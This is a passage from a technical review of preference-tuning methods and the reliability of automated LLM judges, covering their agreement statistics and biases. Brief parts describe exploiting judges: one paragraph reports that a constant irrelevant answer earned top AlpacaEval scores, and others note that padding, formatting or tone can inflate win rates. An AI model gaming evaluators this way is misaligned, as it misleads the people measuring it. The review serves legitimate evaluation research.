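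With Llama, BNF avoided most of DPO's loss on GSM8K and more than half of its loss on CRUX, but gained 16 points on Arena-Hard, compared with DPO's 26. IPO and KTO avoided both losses and gained 15 and 10 points on Arena-Hard. No method matched DPO's gain while keeping Llama's other scores intact. With Mistral, SLiC-HF did slightly better than DPO on all three tests, while IPO raised CRUX and lowered GSM8K by 7 points.

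Mao and colleagues also tuned Llama with BNF after hiding one answer from every pair. The Arena-Hard score fell from 52.1% to 48.4%, and GSM8K rose from 77.0% to 80.1%. They take this as a sign of less over-fitting, which is plausible. But the coding score, CRUX, stayed about 3 points below its starting level with or without complete pairs, so its drop did not depend on having them.

Liu and colleagues' results for the base version of Mistral-7B show a similar trade-off between methods. KTO scored 46.6% on GSM8K, compared with 38.8% for the SFT model and 31.8% for DPO. KTO was within a point of DPO on TruthfulQA, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.9%, compared with DPO's 20.6%. A different team had trained the KTO model, so its settings may account for part of the difference. Choosing between the two by AlpacaEval alone would favor the DPO model, which solved about 195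 fewer GSM8K problems.

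## How often do automated judges agree with people and with known answers?

Automated judges typically agree with a person's choice between two answers about 80% to 85% of the time, roughly as often as two people agree with each other. When one answer is right and the other wrong, judges pick the right one 65% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. A judge mostly gives the same verdict when run again, though that verdict can still be wrong.

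### What the 2023 comparison counted

Language models became widely used as judges after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They counted it as agreement when two raters, given the same prompt and the same two answers, reached the same verdict. This doesn't measure whether the preferred answer was correct.

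Later papers quote very different figures for the agreement between people. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives 81%, while *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 63%. Both can be right, because people could also call a pair a tie, and the 81% excludes ties while the 63% probably includes them. Excluding ties removes the closest pairs and raises the agreement expected by chance from about a third to a half.

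A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other could still agree with them more often. If 90% of people prefer one answer in every pair and 10% prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a random person 90% of the time.

### Cohen's kappa

Some agreement is luck, since two raters who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

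$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs of answers from models A and B and agree on 80. If each prefers A half the time, chance agreement is $0.5\times0.5 + 0.5\times0.5 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.80-0.50)/0.50 = 0.60$. If A is much stronger and each prefers it 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$. The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of −0.11.

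In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students recorded whether each required step was present in legal analyses written by GPT-5.4. They agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for three raters was only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters had little to disagree about, so it is best read alongside the raw agreement rate.

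### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of judges so far is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, using three sets of answer pairs:

- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from people, who could also call a tie.
- JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs, on subjects including mathematics and coding, with labels based on which answer is objectively correct.
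- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

The table shows nine of the judges, with their rank among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement (%) | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement (%) | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 0.51 (1) | 96.4 | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 0.49 (2) | 95.6 | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
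| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5 | 0.49 (3) | 79.1 | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 0.47 (5) | 66.4 | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 0.46 (7) | 81.2 | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 0.45 (8) | 66.7 | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 0.45 (9) | 75.1 | 0.49 (14) | 0.81 (14) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8 | 0.43 (17) | 86.8 | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9 | 0.40 (19) | 67.6 | 0.33 (17) | 0.62 (20) |

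### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.51

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the MT-Bench pairs, yet its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute gaps like this to the correction for chance, and warn that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. But the correction is too small to explain the whole gap. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of $(0.849-0.5)/0.5 = 0.70$. With three, chance agreement falls to a third and kappa would be 0.77.

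The two figures probably differ because the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people call 200 of 1,000 pairs ties and split the other 800 evenly, and the judge never calls a tie. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the 800, it matches 680 verdicts, or 68% of the total. Chance agreement is $0.4\times0.5 + 0.4\times0.5 + 0.2\times0 = 0.4$, so kappa is $(0.68-0.40)/0.60 = 0.47$, which is within the range of 0.38 to 0.51 that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench.

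The other two benchmarks support this explanation. Their reference labels contain no ties, and the formula for two equally common verdicts predicts every judge's kappa to within 0.09. On MT-Bench, it overestimates kappa by 0.19 to 0.25. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, reports a more consistent pair of figures, 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, which imply chance agreement of about 36%, close to what three verdicts would produce.

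For Gemini, about 15 of the 34 points between agreement and kappa come from the correction for chance, and the other 19 apparently come from ties. The kappa of 0.51 therefore suggests that the judge often picks a winner where people see a tie. It doesn't mean that the judge is close to guessing when people have a clear preference. The extra verdicts distort a win rate very little if they split evenly between the two models. But if the judge favors one model's style, that model could win most of the pairs that people consider equal.

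### Human preferences and correct answers

The 21 judges perform similarly on MT-Bench, where their kappas span only 0.14, but on JudgeBench their kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. The rankings also change. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where it picks the correct answer only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Minimax M2.7 ranks seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are near the top on all three benchmarks.

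Part of this reshuffling is noise. Judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, while the standard error of one kappa is about 0.015, so many of the ranks could easily change with a different sample. The differences on JudgeBench are much too large to be noise, since the judges' scores span more than 30 points and the standard error for 350 pairs at 80% agreement is about 2 points.

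The benchmarks also measure different abilities. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge recognises correct answers, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, all three scored between 0.45 and 0.46. A judge can evidently get much better at spotting errors without agreeing more often with people, who may not have noticed the errors or may have cared more about something else.

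Many published gains from preference tuning were measured using the weaker judges in this comparison, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. On JudgeBench, these three failed to pick the right answer in 25% to 33% of pairs. JudgeBench is a hard test, so they probably make fewer mistakes on AlpacaEval's simple requests. Their mistakes are a greater concern on Arena-Hard's technical prompts, where correctness matters more.

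Norman and colleagues switched off or sharply limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison even. Judges may do better when they can work through a problem before answering. The newest judges tested date from March 2026, so current models may also score higher.

### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

A judge that always picks the first answer it sees will give the same verdict every time it gets the same prompt, but if the answers are in random order, it is right only half the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs wouldn't improve its accuracy.

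Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But reversing the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, and its JudgeBench kappa was the third lowest, at 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable, at 0.977, but reversing the order changed its verdict on only 2% to 4% of pairs, a difference that can't be seen from the repeatability scores alone.

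Yagubyan measured how much verdicts vary from run to run. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, with the order randomised. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own most common verdict for that pair. About a third of the pairs received the same verdict every time, while eight of the 29 had more than 20% of their verdicts against the majority. Yagubyan had chosen pairs in which the two answers were similar in quality, which makes verdicts more likely to vary than in ordinary use.

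Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement with the 50-run majority also rose with repetition, from 87% for a single run to 90% for three runs and 95% for 11 runs.

A verdict that differs from the judge's majority isn't necessarily wrong, though Yagubyan calls such verdicts incorrect and calculates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 of them. Random reversals also tend to cancel out. On a benchmark with 805 questions, a 14% chance of reversal on each would typically move the win rate by about 1.2 points. AlpacaEval reduces this noise further by using probabilities instead of sampled verdicts.

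Changing the judge or its instructions can distort results more, because the resulting differences may all be in the same direction. Yagubyan's two judges gave the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. With so few questions, the 95% interval for that agreement rate is about 16 points either way, so the result doesn't establish that the judges agree less than people do. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in five of 20 tests.

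In a larger study, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models grade emotional-support conversations. Here too, the grades varied more between judges than between two runs of the same judge, by a factor of about 15. Running one judge repeatedly would therefore have missed most of the uncertainty.

Judges also become less consistent when the answers are close in quality. Feng and colleagues had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. Inconsistent verdicts were about three times as common when all six answers came from one model as when they came from six models of very different ability. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs. A judge that labels on-policy pairs for DPO faces the same problem, since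 the model being trained wrote both answers.

### Judging research proposals

Some tasks have no known answer and need expertise that most people lack. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would rate higher. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers themselves.

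To produce the labels, researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% for revised preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%.

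The 77% figure for human agreement is an approximation. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew one score at random from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion that produced the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so 77% may understate how often a person comparing two proposals would agree with the label.

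The models' scores are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way on 92 pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard errors of chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suggest that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

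Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general agentic benchmarks, yet both performed near chance on TASTE. MT-Bench's typical requests need no research experience, so a high score on it doesn't guarantee good judgment on a specialised task either.

### Where judges do as well as people

The evidence for automated judges is strongest on everyday requests. Twenty of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, including small, cheap models such as Qwen 3 8B, agreed with people on at least 80% of the untied MT-Bench pairs, about the same as the 81% agreement between people. The best judges also do well on questions with a correct answer, scoring 96% on JudgeBench.

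People are a less reliable standard than these comparisons may suggest. When Feng and colleagues gave people complex comparisons in both orders, about a third of the people's verdicts were inconsistent, compared with nearly a quarter for the best automated judges on difficult pairs. InstructGPT's trained labelers also often disagreed with one another. Some disagreements between a judge and a person therefore come from the person's error, or from a difference in taste that no judge could resolve.

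Judges can also rank systems correctly while getting individual answers wrong. In Raina and colleagues' legal study, three leading models graded how thoroughly each step of an analysis was carried out. Their grades correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average of three students' grades, yet every model and every student ranked the three tested prompts in the same order. Averages over many answers can agree even when single grades don't, which also helps to explain how AlpacaEval's rankings can match Chatbot Arena's so closely.

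High agreement does not always show skill, though. The same three models matched the students on 96% to 98% of the yes-or-no labels for whether a step was present, but nearly every step was present, so a judge that always answered yes would have done about as well.

Rare errors create a similar problem for judges that monitor products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes judges that check millions of messages for MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the problems they flagged were real, because real failures were so rare that even occasional false alarms outnumbered them. The company changed some judge models, softened the grading instructions and required several runs to agree before flagging a message. Afterwards, 49% of flagged problems were real, and the judges still caught every case in a test set of made-up severe failures. Judges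 with that record are useful for choosing which messages a person should review, but the test set doesn't show how many subtler failures they missed.

### How to validate a judge

Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure, alongside raw agreement.
2. Show every pair in both orders and measure how far the share of wins for the first answer departs from one half.
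3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses disabled so that each run is new.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that the departure in step 2 is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B. Researchers should also say how they treated ties, and they should calculate agreement and kappa on the same pairs. Otherwise, they will recreate the discrepancy in the MT-Bench results. Since rankings change so much between benchmarks, researchers should also test a judge on a sample of the task it will grade.

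Google published similar guidance in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company recommends checking whether scores stay stable over repeated runs, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge. Google also suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the grade for accuracy.

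Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, argues that judges with highly correlated outputs should count for less in a panel. A standard formula shows why. If $n$ judges have equally large errors and any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

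independent judges. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is $5/3$, or about 1.7. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.

Human labels on a small random sample can correct errors that all the judges share. Suppose a judge compares two models on 805 instructions and prefers the new one on 55%. People then label a random 100 of those instructions and prefer the new model on 46, where the judge preferred it on 52. The judge overstated the new model's win rate by 6 points on the sample, so the corrected win rate is $55 - 6 = 49\%$. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

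The corrected win rate is less precise than the judge's original 55%, whose standard error of 1.8 points doesn't account for the judge's bias. If the judge and the people disagreed on 20 of the 100 instructions, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. Giving the judge's verdicts the best possible weight reduces the error to 4.1 points, so at 80% agreement, hundreds of these verdicts add about as much precision as 47 more human labels.

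## Which features of an answer mislead a judge?

Padding, formatting and tone still affect the newest judges, but the order of two answers hardly does. Preference tuning can easily change an answer's length, style and resemblance to the judge's own writing, and any of these changes could raise a model's win rate without improving the content. Evaluation programs randomise the order of answers or try both orders, so tuning has no effect on where an answer appears.

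### Position

Researchers test for position bias by swapping the two answers and asking the judge again. In their July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang did this with four Qwen3 models and four releases of MiniMax's M2. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one is clearly better and the other often has superficial appeal. Swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model, which was the weakest judge, and 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models, which were the strongest.

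The more accurate judges changed fewer verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped (correlation −0.96). This is partly arithmetic, because a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that changes 32% of its verdicts therefore can't average more than 84% accuracy across both orders.

A judge may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtracted these chance changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% after a plain repetition, so position accounted for about 6 in 100. They tested other features in the same way:

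| Verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance | Order swapped | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Emotional tone | Fake citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 16 | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 21 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 3 | 19 | 38 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 13 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 29 |
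| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 35 | 26 |

The two older judges strongly favoured whichever answer came first. The five judges from 2026 had almost no such preference.

Position matters more when the choice is hard. Across 17 judges, Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 13% to 38%. The changes don't always favour one position. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts, but the first answer's share of wins was only 2 percentage points from half.

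The usual remedy for position bias is order swapping, in which the judge sees each pair in both orders and the program combines the verdicts. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer in 20% of pairs and prefers the tuned model 70% of the time in the rest. The tuned model's win rate is 76% if its answers always come first and 56% if they always come second. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first and gives 66%. This is still closer to 50% than the judge's real preference of 70%, so position bias can make a true gain look smaller even after swapping.

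Soumik combined the two verdicts by calling a tie whenever they disagreed. This raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 1 to 5 points for five judges, but lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11 points. People had judged 24% of the MT-Bench sample to be ties, whereas every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so each tie there counts as an error. The drop therefore doesn't show that swapping is harmful for estimating an average win rate.

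### Length

Yang and colleagues also added a fixed string of harmless padding to answers. The padding misled the weakest judge 55% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13% of the time. The researchers don't specify which answer they padded, so these rates are better for comparing judges than for estimating the judges' preference for long answers.

Norman and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including some much weaker than the MiniMax models. But they used the original MT-Bench pairs, without adding anything to the answers, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, while the standard error for 2,391 pairs is about 0.02.

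A correlation between length and wins on natural answers shows whether longer answers win more often, but not why. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so a positive correlation doesn't prove that the judge is biased. The correlation can also miss a bias if the longer answers ramble or contain more mistakes, because the two effects cancel. Padding an answer adds words without changing the facts, so it can reveal how a judge responds to extra words, but not how often real answers contain them.

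Five judges took both kinds of test. Soumik used 50 pairs, each with a short answer averaging 64 words and an expanded version of about 178 words that was meant to add no facts. The score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Correlation with natural length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
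| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored expanded answers, but their verdicts on natural answers had no measurable relation to length, so the two studies are compatible. The small negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs.

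The same judges usually picked the longer answer when the extra length was useful. Soumik made another 25 pairs by cutting thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges picked the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

Padding an answer made the newest judges, from 2026, less likely to choose it, whereas it had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of the 2026 judges, padding the worse answer changed at most 3 verdicts in 100, but padding the better one changed 10 to 19. A judge that rewards extra information and penalizes repetition could choose long and short natural answers about equally often, which would also produce a correlation near zero.

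It is debatable whether the judge's lower marks for padded text show bias. Its instructions said to ignore length, but the padded text was also more tiresome to read, and a person might have marked it down too. If preference tuning teaches a model to pad its answers, the padding could raise its win rate with an older judge but may lower it with a new one.

No prompt that Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its length-bias score from −0.04 to +0.26, a shift towards longer answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for length in the final score rather than through the prompt.

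### Style and formatting

Formatting had the largest effect of any feature in Soumik's tests. He paired 50 answers in markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and bulleted lists, with the same content in plain prose, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

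Readers may also find markdown easier to follow. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five automated judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it for 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. The 57% is a rough estimate because it comes from two annotators, one of whom wrote the study, but a rate above 90% is hard to explain by readability alone.

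The preference for markdown also depended on the subject. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose, with a score of −0.45. Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable on technical questions.

Tone also affects verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, with one answer clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. These rewrites changed 29% to 38% of the 2026 judges' verdicts. Nearly all the changes came from rewriting the clearer answer, which lowered the share of verdicts in its favour by 55 to 77 percentage points. Rewriting can also make an explanation less clear, so tone may not account for the whole effect.

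Fake citations had a similar effect. When the better answer ended with an invented book, web address or quotation, the 2026 judges chose it 32 to 39 points less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo had chosen answers with citations slightly more often. Some of the inventions were implausible, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about a bird leaving its nest, so the judges may have been right to reject them, and real citations would be a fairer test.

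Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them. Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat, lowering the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Arena-Hard's style control adjusts the final score instead, but doesn't cover tone or citations.

### The judge's own writing

Judges often pick their own answers. A judge that does so 70% of the time might be biased, or its answers might be better that often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these possibilities by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' real quality.

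That still leaves another explanation. If a model answers a question badly, it may also be bad at judging other answers to that question, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this as follows:

1. Find the prompts on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's.
2. Measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer anyway.
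3. Replace that answer with one from another model that is also worse than the reference, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being better and other models' inferior answers about 32%, so only the 7-point difference is evidence that it favoured its own text. Across 37,448 comparisons on several tasks, subtracting this baseline removed 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

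The remaining 10% varied across judges and tasks. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 judges with up to 3 billion parameters had no self-preference, but the 32-billion-parameter version favoured its own inferior answers by 12 points, and Gemma-2-9B favoured its own by 23 points. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

Three other language models, rather than people, decided which AlpacaEval answers were inferior. Two answers that both lose to the reference can also differ in quality, although the results held up when Roytburg and colleagues matched the answers in other ways. Even if a judge does prefer its own text, it may favor a familiar style without recognizing the text as its own. *Beyond the Surface* identifies both text style and the judge's own post-training data as influences.

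The main concern for preference tuning is that a judge may favor answers written in a style familiar to it. The tuned model is rarely the judge, but it may have learned the judge's style from its training labels, as Lambert argued.

Most of the judges in Roytburg and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024, and there is little evidence on newer ones. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges, including Qwen3.8-27B, scored coaching advice for dental hygiene students. None met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family. But the study was small, used synthetic data and had no expert grades, so it could easily have missed a modest preference.

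Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably reduce a judge's self-preference. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, it reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. A judge unrelated to either model being compared avoids direct self-preference, but it may still favor a style that the tuned model has learned from elsewhere.

### Rubrics and juries

With Soumik's rubric, the judge graded accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, each from 1 to 5, before giving a verdict. On its own, the rubric changed agreement with people on MT-Bench by between −1 and +2 points, which chance could explain. Combining it with step-by-step reasoning and order swapping raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5%. The same combination lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because swapping creates ties.

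Asking about one criterion at a time doesn't reliably help either. Lukassen and colleagues tried it with eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Splitting one question into six raised the average bias slightly for five of the models and lowered it for two.

A jury takes a majority vote over several judges, or over several runs of one judge. To predict how much shared mistakes limit the benefit, Yang and colleagues gave each pair its own probability $q$ of receiving a correct vote:

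$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote and $\rho$ is the correlation between the votes' errors. The beta distribution describes how $q$ varies from pair to pair. If $\rho$ is near 1, most pairs have a $q$ close to 0 or 1, so the votes on a pair are nearly always all correct or all wrong.

Repeated votes by one MiniMax judge on LLMBar had a correlation of about 0.7. The table applies that correlation to a judge that is right 70% of the time and votes three times on each of 100 pairs.

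| Correct votes out of three | Pairs, if errors are independent | Pairs, if errors have a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 20.8 |
| **Majority correct** | **78.4** | **70.4** |

If the judges' errors are independent, the jury is right on 78 pairs, 8 more than a single vote. If their errors are as correlated as in the audit, the jury's advantage falls to less than half a pair, though it still needs three times as many votes. In that case, all three votes are wrong on about 21 pairs, which majority voting can't correct.

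On LLMBar, the formula's predictions for real juries were typically within 0.8 points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by about 8 points. The correlation was higher for repeated votes by Qwen3 judges, at 0.94 to 0.97.

Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest that this is because the same altered answers tended to mislead different judges. For emotional tone, the particular prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a judge changed its verdict. Some rewrites misled almost every judge and others almost none, so a jury would repeat its members' shared mistakes.

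Length control and order swapping didn't protect judged benchmarks from deliberate cheating. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could earn top scores, including a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and none of the 2025 and 2026 bias studies described here repeated the test on newer judges.

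## Can an automated judge tell whether code is correct?

Automated judges catch most faulty code, but many also reject code that works. In a November 2026 study, six current models rejected about 4% of correct short programs. In a preference-tuning experiment earlier that year, GPT-5.4 mini rejected nearly half of the functions that passed their tests. A model trained on those verdicts instead of test results solved fewer hard problems than it had before.

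### Learning from single answers

The experiment built on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It needs only single answers marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs. The name comes from two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With equal weights for good and bad answers, the loss for an answer $y$ is

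$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y)-z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-\rho(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

As in DPO, $\rho(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, which measures how much likelier tuning has made the answer. The reference point $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the model has moved overall. Before training, both are zero and every answer has a loss of 0.5. When $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and an answer's log-ratio is +5, the loss has fallen to $1-\sigma(0.4) = 0.40$ if the answer is good and risen to 0.60 if it is bad.

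KTO can use problems on which every attempt failed, whereas DPO has to discard them because it needs a passing program to pair with a failing one. *SLIME* (2026) notes that developers can also weight good and bad answers differently when one kind is much rarer, but this can lower scores. When Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) weighted failing programs 2.5 times as heavily in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, their model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 4.9%.

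### Testing each function separately

Target-DPO singles out the faulty lines of a program. Nechnech and colleagues' method, STEP-KTODER, instead labels each function separately:

1. A larger model rewrites a known solution as several functions. The researchers keep the new version only if it still passes the original tests.
2. The larger model proposes test inputs for each function, and running the known solution supplies the expected outputs.
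3. The model being tuned receives the program with the function bodies removed and fills them in, eight times per problem.
4. The original tests label each complete program. The new tests label each function, which runs inside the known solution so that mistakes elsewhere can't affect the result.
5. Training adds a KTO loss for each function to the KTO loss for the whole program.

The two kinds of label sometimes conflict. In one task-scheduling problem, a program passed every original test even though one of its functions could return too small a number. STEP-KTODER rewards the program and penalizes the function. Leaving these conflicting cases out of the function-level training removed the method's advantage over KTO on BigCodeBench Hard.

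The function labels also identified real faults. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions marked as faulty with correct versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9%, and replacing functions marked as correct fixed 1.2%.

### A gain of two problems

The table converts the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct into the number of problems solved. The last column shows STEP-KTODER with a judge's labels for the functions. The LiveCodeBench counts assume 268 problems, the number that best fits the published scores.

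| Benchmark (problems) | Before | DPO | KTO | STEP-KTODER | With judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (164) | 131 | 133 | 137 | 137 | 134 |
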